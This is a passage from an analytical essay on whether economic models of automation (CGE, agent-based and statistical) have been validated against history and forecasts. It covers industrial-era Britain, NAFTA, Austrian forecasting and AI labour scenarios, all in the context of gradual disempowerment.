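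Suppose a modeller simulates a town whose supermarkets installed self-checkouts. An easy test is whether the model reproduces stylised facts, such as unemployment rising when sales fall. Many models pass this, including ones that make conflicting predictions about automation. Matching the town's actual unemployment year by year is harder. But if nobody knows how fast cashiers retrain, the modeller can choose whichever speed gives the right unemployment, and the match then shows little more than that the model is flexible. The test is most convincing when the modeller takes the retraining speed from a survey in another town and can't change it, because the model could then easily fail.

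### Sixty years of nearly stagnant wages

In early industrial Britain, workers became much more productive long before they became much better off. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Friedrich Engels published his account of the misery of English workers in 1845, around the time this period of slow wage growth was ending.

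As *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* points out, a gap between productivity and pay is the same as a fall in the labour share. Allen's figures for 1780 to 1840 imply that labour's share fell by almost a quarter, for example from 60% to 46%. His own series for the labour share shows a fall from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the mid-nineteenth. Capital's share rose from about 20% to over 40%, partly at the expense of landowners, and the rate of profit rose from about 10% to over 20%.

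Allen explained this with a model much simpler than a CGE model, in which labour, capital and land make a single product. Only capitalists and landlords save, because household budgets from the period show that workers on average did not. Investment as a share of output is

I/Y = 0.196 × capital's share + 0.138 × land's share

When inventions speed up after 1800, each worker can produce more, but only with more equipment, buildings and housing. Capital becomes scarce, so its owners take most of the gains. They save part of the extra income, which pays for more capital. The formula puts investment at 6.7% of output if capital and land each receive 20% of income, and at 9.2% if capital receives 40% and land 10%. By the middle of the century the economy has enough capital to use the new technology fully, and wages begin to keep up with productivity.

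Some of the match with history is automatic. Allen took the workforce and the amount of land from historical records and chose productivity growth so that simulated GDP equalled actual GDP. He set the production formula using income shares for 1770 and 1860, when labour received 68% and 58%. Both figures are higher than the rounded ones he gives for the trend. He also lowered the saving rate for the 1760s and 1770s to improve the fit.

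But he didn't use income shares from between 1770 and 1860, or from after 1860. The model still reproduced the timing of the wage stagnation, the doubling of the profit rate between 1800 and 1840, and the later recovery of wages. Its errors were larger after 1860, when Britain opened up to cheap imported grain, foreign investment and mass emigration, which the model leaves out. This is better evidence for the model than a curve fitted to every data point would be, though nearly all the settings come from Britain, whose history the model is supposed to explain.

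Historians also disagree about what happened. Gregory Clark estimates that wages grew faster and GDP more slowly than Allen assumes, which would make workers the main winners. Allen criticises these estimates and reports that his model works almost as well when recalibrated to Clark's wages. He kept his own higher GDP growth, though, so this only partly answers Clark. Other historians blame the stagnation on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen suggests that these may have been incidental, since his model fits without them, but another explanation could fit the same few decades equally well.

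The reason the pause ended matters most for gradual disempowerment. In Allen's model, it ended because the new capital needed workers. He estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.2, which makes them strong complements. If capital starts with 40% of income and then grows by 20% relative to the effective amount of labour, its share falls to about 24% with an elasticity of 0.2 but rises to about 42% with an elasticity of 2. The investment that ended the pause would therefore have reduced British workers' share of income if machines had been good substitutes for people. So although Allen's model reproduces the recovery, it doesn't show that a similar pause caused by AI would end.

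### A model that matched trade but not incomes

Harley and Crafts (2000), in *Simulating the Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*, used a CGE model to settle a different dispute. They believed that productivity grew rapidly in only a few industries, chiefly cotton and iron. Peter Temin objected that this didn't fit the export records, because Britain also kept exporting many other manufactured goods.

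Harley and Crafts built a model of the 1841 economies of Britain and the rest of the world, then simulated 1770 by giving the model fewer workers, less capital and older technology. In the simulated 1770, a unit of cotton cloth took more than eleven times as much labour as in 1841. The table compares results from a working version of the model with historical estimates.

| Growth from 1770 to 1841 | Historical estimate | Model |
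|---|---|---|
| Cotton output | 125-fold | 98-fold |
| Farm output | 2.0-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Cotton exports | 253-fold | 239-fold |
| Metal exports | 4.5-fold | 31-fold |
| Exports of other traded manufactures | 2.1-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Real wage | About 20% | About 40% |

The model greatly overstates the growth in metal exports but reproduces the growth in the disputed exports well. Harley and Crafts argue that a growing population needed more food than British farms could supply cheaply, so Britain had to export other goods to pay for imported food. They tested this explanation by removing the limits on farmland from an otherwise similar simulation. Exports of other traded manufactures then grew only 1.2-fold, which supports the explanation.

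The model does much worse on incomes. Its real wage grows twice as much as in the estimates Harley and Crafts used. Multiplying the model's quantities of labour, capital and land by their simulated prices gives labour about 52% of income in both 1770 and 1841, so the model does not reproduce Engels' pause. This is partly because its formula for services and several industries always gives labour 60% of the income there. That was a reasonable simplification for a study of trade, but the result shows that a model can reproduce much of a transition and still miss changes in how income is divided, which matter for disempowerment.

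Looking back on this work in *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium*, Harley (2019) calls general equilibrium models indispensable for estimating the size of different effects, though they don't easily show how the effects come about. One effect was that foreigners received much of the benefit from British inventions, as British export prices fell by nearly half relative to import prices between 1800 and 1850. By the late 1820s, a standard piece of calico cost about a fifth as much, relative to other goods, as in the early 1780s.

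Simulations of the same economy can also disagree about what would have happened if history had gone differently. *The Growing Dependence of Britain on Trade during the Industrial Revolution* (Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor, 2014) simulated the near-disappearance of Britain's trading partners by cutting their land, labour and capital to a twentieth of their actual levels. This reduced British welfare by 3 to 4% in the 1760s and by 25 to 30% in the 1850s. Harley had estimated that self-sufficiency in 1860 would have cost only about 6% of national income. Historical data can't easily show which estimate is closer, because Britain never stopped trading. A CGE model is also built to match the data for its starting year, so matching the 1850s perfectly wouldn't show that its estimate of the loss was right.

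*A quantitative model of the British industrial revolution, 1780-1850* (Stokey 2001) covers most of the same period. According to Clark and colleagues, Stokey recognised that imposing different levels of trade on a model of Britain alone has serious limits. Such a model cannot show how trade affects income because it leaves out other regions and the prices at which they trade, and it cannot show anything about cotton because it does not separate industries.

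### Models with the Industrial Revolution built in

Some models reproduce industrialisation because their assumptions make it inevitable. Mokyr and Voth (2009), in *Understanding growth in Europe, 1700–1870*, describe one by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott with two technologies. Productivity grows by 3.2% per 35-year generation in farming and by 52% in the modern sector, which nobody uses at first. If the modern technology has to become ten times as productive before anyone adopts it, that takes about six generations. The date of the industrial revolution therefore depends on the modellers' chosen growth rates. By some measures, farming and industry became more productive at fairly similar rates when growth accelerated in Britain, so the model may get the outcome right for the wrong reason. The same could be true of any simulation that automates tasks on a fixed schedule.

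Testing a model on several countries can expose this kind of problem. In a model by Michael Kremer, more people have more ideas, so growth speeds up as the population rises. It predicts the growth of the world's population over a million years surprisingly well. But Mokyr and Voth point out that larger European countries didn't grow faster than smaller ones, and China's population rose from 130 million to 420 million between 1650 and 1850 without an industrial revolution.

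The historical evidence for Korinek's model of people and machines competing for land is mixed. In the simplest version, halving the number of workers on the same land raises the wage by about 41%. The Black Death killed a third to a half of Europe's population, and wages rose sharply everywhere. But Korinek also borrowed Malthus's link between income and population, and Mokyr and Voth find little evidence for the strong form of this theory, in which population growth always pushes wages back to subsistence.

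### Automation and American wages since 1980

For recent decades, economists can compare many groups of workers instead of relying on a single national history. Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race and whether they were born in the United States. They used the amount of routine work each group did and the fall in labour's share in its industries to estimate how many tasks the group had lost to automation. A group with many assembly-line workers would score higher than one with many nurses. According to Axios' *How automation led to stagnant wages and inequality* (2021), they calculated that relative wage declines among workers doing routine tasks in rapidly automating industries account for 50 to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure since 1980.

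Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks At Work*, added a measure of new tasks and studied 1980 to 2016. When a group of workers lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wage fell by 12% relative to other groups and its hours worked per person fell by 8.2%. When new tasks added 10% to a group's work, its relative wage rose by 8.5% and its hours by 26%. Automation and new tasks together account for 67 to 84% of the changes in wages between groups. An older explanation, in which technology makes skilled workers more productive, accounts for only a few percentage points.

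This is strong evidence that displacement affects relative wages, but weaker evidence about whether automation made workers as a whole poorer. If one group's wage falls by 12% relative to another's, the first group may have lost 12% while the second stayed the same, or the first may have stayed the same while the second gained almost 14%. Comparing the groups can't distinguish these cases because it leaves out any gain that everyone shared. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore need a full model to estimate actual wages, including assumptions about how displaced workers compete with others for the remaining tasks.

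The task-loss measure also can't explain why labour's share fell in those industries, because Acemoglu and Restrepo used that fall to construct it.

### Why did the American labour share fall?

The US labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to official figures. *Resolving the automation paradox*, by the economist David Autor and B.N. Kausik, lists five leading explanations: new technology, globalisation, changes in market structure, weaker unions and demographic change. A modeller who ignores the other four may blame automation for their effects. If automation caused only half of the fall, a model calibrated to the whole fall would make each automated task look about twice as harmful as it was. Moll and colleagues attributed the entire fall between 1980 and 2014 to automation, and they recognised this risk.

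Other facts can help separate the explanations. *Back to the Surplus* (2022) uses a model of the post-war US economy that includes both automation and labour institutions. It starts with settings for 1978 to 1983, then changes one cause at a time to its value for 1996 to 2001. Without an increase in automation, the model underestimates the rise in investment, because a fall in labour's share should usually come with a smaller role for capital in that case. More automation can explain the fall in labour's share, the rise in investment and capital's larger share of costs. This supports automation as a major cause, although the later settings were adjusted to fit the period.

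*Latent changes in the labour share* (Goos and van't Klooster, 2026) splits the fall in labour's share of income into changes within sectors and shifts between them. Most of the fall happened within sectors, as the usual model of automation predicts. Shifts between sectors had little overall effect only because large changes in consumer demand cancelled each other out. If those changes stop cancelling out, the labour share could rise or fall for reasons that a single-sector model leaves out. Goos and van't Klooster conclude that AI will not inevitably keep reducing the labour share.

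Autor and Kausik argue that the fall in labour's share helped to raise American wages because it came with enough extra output. They prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives workers the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. They estimate that the actual share was above this level in all 12 rich countries they studied. In the United States, a 1% fall in the labour share (for example, from 60% to 59.4%) would raise wages by 2.4%. On this estimate, the falling labour share accounts for about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

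The size of this effect depends on an arbitrary choice of units. In the simplest version of their formula, a 1% fall in the labour share changes the wage by

(λ × ln k − 1) percent

Here λ is the labour share and k is capital per hour of work. If λ is 0.6 and k is $180, the wage rises by 2.1%. If the same capital is measured in thousands of dollars, k is 0.18 and the formula gives a 2% fall in the wage. The result changes because the formula holds productivity constant while the labour share changes, and the meaning of "constant" depends on the unit. The 16% figure is therefore weak evidence. Autor and Kausik also acknowledge that a falling labour share would lower wages if market power caused it.

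The more modest claim, that wages can rise while labour's share of income falls, doesn't depend on this formula. In Britain between 1780 and 1840, wages rose slightly while labour's share fell.

### How agent-based models have fared

Some agent-based modellers try to reproduce the history of a single industry in "history-friendly" models. In the 1990s, Franco Malerba, Richard Nelson, Luigi Orsenigo and Sidney Winter built an early one of the computer industry. Firms in the model first sell mainframes to large organisations. The microprocessor then arrives and creates a market for personal computers. With suitable settings, one firm dominates mainframes, as IBM did, but has less control over the personal computer market. The modellers can change an assumption, such as how loyal customers are to a brand, and see whether the outcome changes.

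Reproducing an industry's history in a model shows whether a historian's explanation works when written as precise rules. It doesn't show that the explanation is correct, because the modellers chose the rules and settings to reproduce that history. A model of one industry also can't show what happens to people who lose their jobs and leave the industry.

Economists usually test ABMs of whole economies against stylised facts. Models in the Keynes + Schumpeter family produce long-run growth with irregular recessions, investment that fluctuates more than output, and a few large firms among many small ones. Matching many such facts at once is an achievement, but these facts hold both in decades when labour's share rises and in decades when it falls, so they reveal little about automation. Dosi and colleagues linked their two labour markets to broad historical periods, which is much looser than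 matching a path year by year. The loop that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reproduced came from a recession rather than a technological transition.

Nobody appears to have tested a macroeconomic ABM of automation against a complete past transition, from the arrival of a technology to the recovery of the workers it displaced. Such a test would have little data to draw on. Allen notes that Nicholas Crafts estimated British GDP for only five of the years between 1760 and 1860, while an ABM may have dozens of settings to estimate. Chance also makes testing difficult. Mokyr and Voth describe a model by Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti in which two identical economies can follow very different paths because one has better luck early on. An ABM run 50 times produces 50 histories, which can be compared with only one British Industrial Revolution.

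### What happened to the telephone operators

The mechanisation of American telephone exchanges would be a more manageable test. Connecting calls was once among the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the US network. Cities changed over at different times, so the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross could compare those that had mechanised with those that had not.

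"Answering the Call of Automation" found that most telephone operators' jobs disappeared when their exchanges were automated. Ten years later, women who had been operators were more likely than similar women elsewhere to have lower-paid work or no job. But young women who entered the labour market after the change were as likely to have jobs as young women before it, because clerical and service work grew.

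A good model should reproduce both the existing operators' losses and the younger women's success. Everyone ends up in a job in Lennox and Dixon's model, so it would reproduce the younger women's success but not the operators' unemployment. Bordot and Lorentz's model could explain the operators' difficulties through lost skills, but its automation also sharply reduces total employment. The occupational network of del Rio-Chanona and colleagues might come closest, since it makes some moves between occupations harder than others. But it assumes a constant total number of jobs, so it couldn't explain where the new clerical jobs came from.

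The different dates also allow a demanding test. A modeller could estimate how easily women changed occupations using only cities that still had operators. With those settings fixed, the modeller could then enter the dates when the other cities mechanised and compare the results with census records. The Great Depression would complicate national totals, but it matters less for comparisons between cities in the same year.

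### What no past transition can test

In all these cases, there was plenty of work that machines couldn't do. According to *Are We Living in the Middle of an Industrial Revolution?* (1997), the modern sector of industrialising Britain employed perhaps 10% of workers. Most of the rest worked with much the same technology as a century earlier. Past transitions therefore can't show what happens when machines can also do the jobs that displaced workers move into.

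Two models can pass the same historical test and still give very different predictions for such a future. In the earlier example of automated tasks, complements and substitutes gave labour shares only about four percentage points apart when machines were 30% cheaper, but about 49 points apart when they were 99% cheaper. Historical records could easily be too imprecise to show the smaller difference. For example, Allen's main series has labour's share falling from about 60% to around half, while his figures in the prices of the time show a fall from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841.

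History is more useful for estimating how quickly economies adjust. Inventors developed many electrical and other technologies between 1860 and 1900, but several decades passed before measured productivity growth increased. Atkeson and Kehoe (2001) studied this delay in *The Transition to a New Economy After the Second Industrial Revolution*. Historians attribute it to factories adopting new technologies slowly and then needing time to learn to use them. AI could spread much faster than electric motors, so a modeller should try a range of adoption speeds.

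History can also show which assumptions are too rigid. O'Rourke, Rahman and Taylor (2007) point out in *Trade, Knowledge, and the Industrial Revolution* that technology favoured unskilled workers in the early Industrial Revolution but skilled workers in recent decades. A model in which technology always favours the same group can't match both periods. In their model, innovators develop whichever kind of technology is more profitable, so the favoured group can change. This flexibility could also matter in models of AI, which may put highly paid work at greater risk.

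### Votes during industrialisation

A model that links work to political influence should also reproduce the history of voting rights. In Britain, the Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to many middle-class men during Engels' pause, when labour's share of income was still falling. Many urban working men gained the vote in 1867 and many rural ones in 1884. In 1918, Parliament extended the vote to almost all men and to most women over 30.

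The earlier two-equation illustration fails this test. If votes alone give people an influence of 0.2, a fall in labour's share from 60% to 50% lowers their influence from 0.81 to 0.75. But the equations can't produce an extension of the vote, because v, the influence people have without any income, never changes. Parliament increased something like v four times in less than a century. Most workers didn't get the vote until wages were rising, so the record doesn't rule out a link between workers' economic position and their political rights, but the link can't be as simple as the one in the equations.

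To reproduce this history, a modeller would need a third equation for how people gain or lose political rights. The equation might include the threat of revolt, competition between parties, or the state's need for workers and soldiers. All of these were present in nineteenth-century Britain, so we can't tell from its four reforms which mattered most, or whether voting rights would outlast the need for workers.

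## Have the models predicted anything they were not fitted to?

Few models of whole economies have been tested on forecasts published before the outcome was known, when the modeller couldn't adjust the model to fit it. More often, researchers give a model only the data from before a certain date and compare its results with what came later, which economists call an out-of-sample test. This is weaker than a published forecast, because the researchers may already know the outcome when they choose the settings, but it is stronger than fitting the model to the whole period. No such test covers an economy in which AI does most of the work, so the record mainly shows how far to trust the methods.

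### What CGE models expected of NAFTA

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) began to remove trade barriers between the United States, Canada and Mexico in 1994. Several teams had used CGE models to forecast its effects. *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models* (Kehoe, 2003) checked three of the most prominent models and found that they had drastically underestimated the growth in trade and poorly predicted which industries would be affected most.

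*The Challenge of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reform* (Kehoe, 2014) compared one of these models, by Horacio Sobarzo, with two decades of data. The table shows some of the results for American and Canadian exports to Mexico, relative to Mexico's GDP.

| Industry | Predicted change | Actual change, 1989–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | −12% | +576% |
| Chemicals | −3% | +219% |
| Beverages | −2% | +189% |
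| Non-electrical machinery | +21% | +116% |
| Wood | +12% | +3% |
| Petroleum | −7% | −71% |

Across all 21 industries, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was −0.12, where 1 would mean the two moved together perfectly and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The model therefore did not help identify which industries would grow most.

A much cruder rule did better. Kehoe found that industries tended to grow faster when a larger share of their trade was in products that the countries had barely traded before, with a correlation of 0.47. A standard CGE model misses this growth because it scales up the trade that already exists. Suppose Mexico buys $1 million of a certain vaccine from the United States. If lower tariffs raise purchases by half in the model, the total is only $1.5 million, even if new exporters actually enter the market and sell $50 million. A CGE model of AI could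 have a similar weakness, because its starting data come from years in which AI did very little work on its own.

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach (2016), in *Quantitative Trade Models*, tested the standard model of the Global Trade Analysis Project (GTAP), which many governments and international organisations use. They ran it on four later trade agreements, including those between the United States and Australia and between China and New Zealand. The eight correlations, one for each direction of trade in each agreement, ranged from −0.36 to 0.27 and averaged zero. The correlations for the rule about barely traded products averaged 0.49.

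But the same GTAP model did well in *Predicting the effects of NAFTA with the BDS, GTAP, and EK models* (Fox, Shikher and Tsigas, 2015), which gave it data from before NAFTA. When the elasticity of substitution between different countries' goods was set at 8, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was about 0.9 across 32 trade flows. At 3, the model predicted far too little trade growth. The value of 8 came from research published in 2002, so a forecaster in the early 1990s might well have chosen another number.

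The two studies measured trade differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. The size of the reforms probably matters too. Before NAFTA, tariffs and other barriers added about 31% to the cost of manufactured goods entering Mexico, while tariffs in the four later agreements averaged only about 5% at the start. Removing a small tariff has a small effect, which other changes in the economy can easily hide.

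### Was the comparison fair?

Peter Dixon and Maureen Rimmer, who build computable general equilibrium (CGE) models, object to judging these models by comparing their predictions with what later happened. One model predicted that NAFTA would raise Mexican exports by 50.8%, and exports rose by 140.6% between 1988 and 1999. Dixon and Rimmer point out in *Forecasting with a CGE model* (2009) that many other things also affected Mexican trade in those years. The model's estimate of NAFTA's own contribution might have been right.

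In 1986, Spain joined the European Community and replaced a complicated set of indirect taxes with a value-added tax. According to Kehoe, a computable general equilibrium (CGE) model that included only this policy change predicted consumer prices badly, with a correlation of −0.08 between predictions and outcomes. The correlation rose to 0.94 when economists added the other shocks of that year. For public finances, the policy change alone gave a correlation of 0.99. The model was therefore useful for predicting the tax's effect on government revenue, but accurate price predictions also required information about the other shocks, which nobody had in advance.

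Dixon and Rimmer therefore tried to forecast the economy as a whole, including changes that had nothing to do with trade policy. They used a CGE model of the United States to forecast the output of 503 products from 1998 to 2005, with only the information available in 1998. They took growth in GDP and other totals from official forecasts, and mostly assumed that the trends in technology and consumer tastes from 1992 to 1998 would continue.

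The model's average error was 18.9% of actual output. The whole economy grew by only about 22%, but some products changed by much more. Output of slippers fell by 66%, while output of computer accessories such as printers more than tripled. Extending each product's own past trend would have given an average error of about 33%, so the model's error was 42% lower.

Dixon and Rimmer then replaced their assumptions with the true figures, one group at a time.

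| Information in the forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Only what was available in 1998 | 18.9% |
| Adding actual figures for economic totals and energy | 17.7% |
| Adding actual shifts in trade | 11.6% |
| Adding actual changes in technology and tastes | 4.6% |

The model is therefore fairly good at estimating how a known change in technology affects hundreds of industries, but it can't predict the change itself. Its worst forecast was for asbestos products, where it predicted a 51% rise in output and output fell by 40%. The data for 1992 to 1998 had seemed to show vehicle and aircraft manufacturers using more asbestos per unit of output, and Dixon and Rimmer had extended that trend. A modeller who extends recent trends in automation could overestimate or underestimate future automation in the same way. The test also covered only output, so it doesn't show whether the model could have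 predicted wages or the labour share.

### A simulated Austrian for every real one

Until recently, agent-based modellers rarely attempted such forecasts, and critics argued that a model with so many adjustable settings could reproduce any pattern. Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) answered this criticism in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* by taking most settings directly from official statistics. Their model of Austria simulates about 8.9 million people, along with firms in more than 60 industries, banks and a government.

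They started the model from the actual state of the economy in each of 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019. From each starting point they ran 500 simulations of up to three years, averaged them, and compared the average with what happened. They did the same with a standard model of the type central banks use, and with a simple statistical rule that predicts each quarter's growth from the previous quarter's. The table shows the typical error in the predicted level of GDP.

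| Forecast horizon | Simple rule | Central-bank type of model | ABM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.52% | 0.51% | 0.51% |
| 4 quarters | 1.26% | 1.36% | 1.33% |
| 12 quarters | 2.89% | 2.78% | 2.97% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The ABM's error after three years was about half that of a more elaborate statistical model with eight variables, but even that difference could be due to chance.

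Matching the usual forecasting tools was an achievement for an ABM, and the model also produces details that those tools leave out, such as forecasts for each sector. The accuracy of these forecasts varied by sector. The ABM was better than a statistical model at forecasting construction, but after three years its error for real estate was nearly four times the statistical model's.

The simulated firms use the same kind of simple rule to predict growth and inflation when they make their plans, so some of the ABM's accuracy may come from that rule, which makes the close match between the two less surprising. Nobody could have made exactly these forecasts at the time, because Poledna and colleagues used revised statistics, some of which Austria publishes four or five years late.

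Forecasting in a crisis is a harder test, because the previous quarter's growth is a poor guide when a government has just closed the shops. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) lists Anton Pichler and colleagues' model of the British economy during the COVID-19 pandemic among the ABMs that predicted at least as well as standard models. Poledna and colleagues also used their ABM to study the Austrian lockdowns, and its results were close to those of the country's main forecasting institutions. Those institutions could also have been wrong, so the agreement doesn't show that the ABM was accurate. In both studies, the modellers supplied the lockdown as an input.

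### Why three good years say little about thirty

A model can leave out a slow change and still forecast well over a few quarters. According to the official figures given earlier, the US labour share fell by about 0.3 percentage points a year between 1987 and 2019. A forecaster who assumed it would never change would have been wrong by less than 0.1 points after one quarter, about 0.9 points after three years, and 9.4 points over the whole period.

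Restarting the model from fresh data hides the problem. If the forecaster updates the labour share every quarter and each time assumes that it will stay constant, the forecasts never drift far from the truth, even though the model doesn't explain why the share is falling. Poledna and colleagues updated their ABM this way 39 times. This is the right way to forecast next year's GDP, but a simulation of gradual disempowerment has to run for decades without new data to correct it.

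The Austrian model also keeps important institutions fixed. Unemployed people always receive 55% of their former net income, and banks always follow the same capital rules. Poledna and colleagues kept these rules constant because the rules didn't change during the period, which was reasonable for the 2010s. But Kulveit and colleagues predict that governments will have less reason to maintain such benefits once they need workers less. A model with a fixed benefit can forecast accurately while the government keeps paying it, but that accuracy isn't evidence about whether the government will stop.

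### How many jobs were at risk?

The best-known forecast about automation came from a statistical model rather than either kind of simulation. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, meaning a probability above 70%, over roughly the next 20 years. They and a group of experts judged whether 70 occupations could be automated, and the model extended these judgements to 702. Melanie Arntz and colleagues later put the figure at 9%, after allowing for the different tasks that people in the same occupation do. For Austria, the first method gave 54% and the second gave 12%.

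Stephany and Lorenz (2021) found in *The Future of Employment Revisited* that most of the gap between estimates of how many jobs are at high risk of automation came from the choice of statistical model rather than from differences in people's tasks. They asked 35 experts in machine learning and industry about the 100 most common occupations in Austria, and analysed the answers with several models. Models that classify each job as either automatable or not, like Frey and Osborne's, classed many more jobs as high-risk than models that allow for degrees of automatability.

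As a simplified example, suppose 60% of experts think machines could do a bookkeeper's job, and the same is true for nine other occupations. A researcher who records only the majority view marks all ten as automatable, so all ten count as high-risk. If the researcher records the 60% instead, none of them counts as high-risk, because the threshold is 70%.

It is hard to say which estimate has turned out better, because neither predicts how many people would lose their jobs. Employers may not adopt a technology that could replace someone, and displaced workers may find other work. The unemployment rate therefore can't confirm or refute the 47% estimate. For the same reason, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues needed an extra assumption to turn the probabilities into lost working hours.

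The ranking of occupations is easier to check. Stephany and Lorenz's experts made ten-year forecasts around the end of 2017. They mostly expected change in office jobs with routine computer work, and less in jobs with long periods of physical work. That fits how people have used AI so far. Korinek and colleagues cite a measure based on use of Anthropic's Claude, in which AI exposure averages 22% in cognitive occupations and 1% in all others. But Stephany and Lorenz also expected professional work with complex information to change less than clerical work. The 22% is an average over clerks, lawyers, managers and programmers, so it can't show whether they were right about that.

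### What would tell the scenarios apart?

The three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues run to the start of 2030, so people can compare them with events as they happen. But all three start from the same estimate of AI use in mid-2026 and barely diverge until after 2027. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI's abilities and adoption each follow an S-shaped curve. The table shows the share of labour's tasks that these curves imply will be done with or by AI.

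| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Start of 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Start of 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17.0% |
| Start of 2030 | 4.0% | 12.0% | 30.0% |

At the start of 2027, the scenarios are a percentage point apart, which is less than the uncertainty in the starting figure. Korinek and colleagues had to estimate that figure from the number of firms that use AI and from records of what people use Claude for, neither of which directly measures the share of work.

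AI's effects on the labour market have been fairly small so far, and studies of starting wages in exposed occupations disagree. Korinek and colleagues note that this is consistent with the effects staying small, but also with their having only just begun.

The labour share fell to a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*. This level isn't comparable with the 56.1% that the substantial scenario reaches in 2030. Korinek and colleagues start from a conventional round figure of 60%, and published labour shares differ by several points depending on, for example, how statisticians treat the income of self-employed people. Only the change over time is informative, and AI can explain little of it yet. Even with the extreme scenario's settings, AI would have automated only about 1.3% of labour's tasks by mid-2026,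 which directly lowers the labour share by about 0.8 points.

By the start of 2028, the direct effect on the labour share would be about 0.3 points in the modest scenario, 1.3 in the substantial one and 4 in the extreme one. But if the labour share kept falling at its 1987–2019 pace, it would lose about 1.2 points between 2024 and 2028 even without AI. Labour share data could therefore show fairly early whether the extreme scenario was happening, but the other two would be hard to tell apart.

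Total unemployment has the same limitation. By 2030 it is 3.9% in the modest scenario and 4.6% in the substantial one, and an ordinary recession could easily produce a larger difference. Only the extreme scenario, at 11.9%, would be unmistakable. Comparing workers in cognitive and non-cognitive occupations is more useful, because a recession or a boom affects both groups to some extent. By 2030, non-cognitive wages rise relative to cognitive wages by less than 1% in the modest scenario, about 6% in the substantial one and about 50% in the extreme one. Employment in each group is also informative, because employers who are reluctant to cut pay may reduce staff instead.

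Another useful sign is where displaced workers go. Between 2010 and 2019, about 19% of unemployed people from cognitive occupations who found a job found it outside those occupations. The modest scenario keeps switching as difficult as it was then, while the substantial and extreme scenarios make it harder. If the two groups of employers kept hiring at their usual relative rates, the share who switch would fall to about 10% under the substantial scenario's setting and about 5% under the extreme scenario's. The share also depends on who loses their job first. Sales and office workers switch in 28% of cases, compared with 10% for managers and professionals. If AI mainly displaced managers and professionals, the overall share could fall to 10% even if switching had become no harder.

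Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities, adoption and productivity gains are growing. These are the model's inputs. If they match the substantial scenario, that would show which scenario the United States is in, but not that the model is right about the consequences. Because anyone can enter other settings, almost any outcome would match some version of the model.

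A real test would follow Dixon and Rimmer's method. In 2028, economists could enter the actual figures for AI use, automation and productivity gains, leave every other setting as Korinek and colleagues published it in 2026, and compare the model's results with actual wages and employment. If AI was then doing 7% of labour's tasks, mostly without human involvement, but cognitive workers' wages had grown faster than everyone else's, that would be strong evidence against the model's account of displacement. A rise in unemployment among electricians and builders would be harder to interpret, because the model leaves out recessions and falls in consumer spending.

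### Why labour data can't measure lost influence

Even a perfect result in 2028 would not test the political half of gradual disempowerment, because the model has no equation for political influence and so makes no predictions about it. In the earlier two-equation illustration, the labour share was an input. A country where votes give people no influence without income and one where votes preserve half their influence could therefore have the same labour share, and we could not tell them apart from wage or employment figures.

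Testing that part would take data on what governments do. Researchers could, for example, ask workers in exposed occupations which policies they want, and check whether governments adopt those policies less often after the workers' pay falls. They would need a comparison group of workers with similar opinions and stable pay, because a change of government could also make the policies less likely.

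Such evidence would build up slowly. Gilens and Page's study covered only about 80 policy issues a year, and those on which the groups agreed were uninformative. By 2030, researchers might have a few hundred issues. Even in the extreme scenario, 88% of the workforce still has a job then, so employers and governments would still need most of the people whose influence researchers are trying to measure.

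## Which results come from the assumptions?

Researchers can't yet measure how much influence people lose, so modellers have to make assumptions about it, and these assumptions also determine many of the economic results. In one sense every result comes from the assumptions, because a program can only work out the consequences of its instructions, but some results follow from them much more directly than others.

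If a modeller programs a simulation to automate 5% of labour's tasks every year and people end up doing fewer tasks, the result follows directly from the instruction. Sahoo's finding that people lose the capacity to challenge AI also follows from an assumption, because that capacity can never rise in the equation. The occupational network of del Rio-Chanona and colleagues is more informative. Long-term unemployment rose among childcare workers, even though they face little automation themselves. That result came from data on which jobs people move between rather than from an assumption, and different data could have produced the opposite.

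A reader can check whether a result only restates an assumption by asking whether any plausible parameter values would have reversed it. If none would, one of the equations may rule out the opposite result. In that case, changing the parameter values will never reverse the result, even if the equation is wrong.

### Changing one number at a time

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a model's results depend on its inputs. The simplest method is to change one input and leave the rest alone. Korinek and colleagues did this for the supply of capital, which they say is not measured and does not help distinguish their scenarios. The table shows GDP and wages in their extreme scenario in 2030, relative to an economy without AI.

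| Extra capital when its rent rises by 1% | 1% | 3% (main version) | 6% | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
| Average wage | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
| Labour share | 41.2% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 49.1% |

The labour share falls well below 60% in every column, mostly because the scenario assumes that AI takes over 27% of labour's tasks. The average wage can rise by almost a third or fall by almost a tenth, so a claim that workers would gain from extreme automation depends heavily on how fast the economy can add capital.

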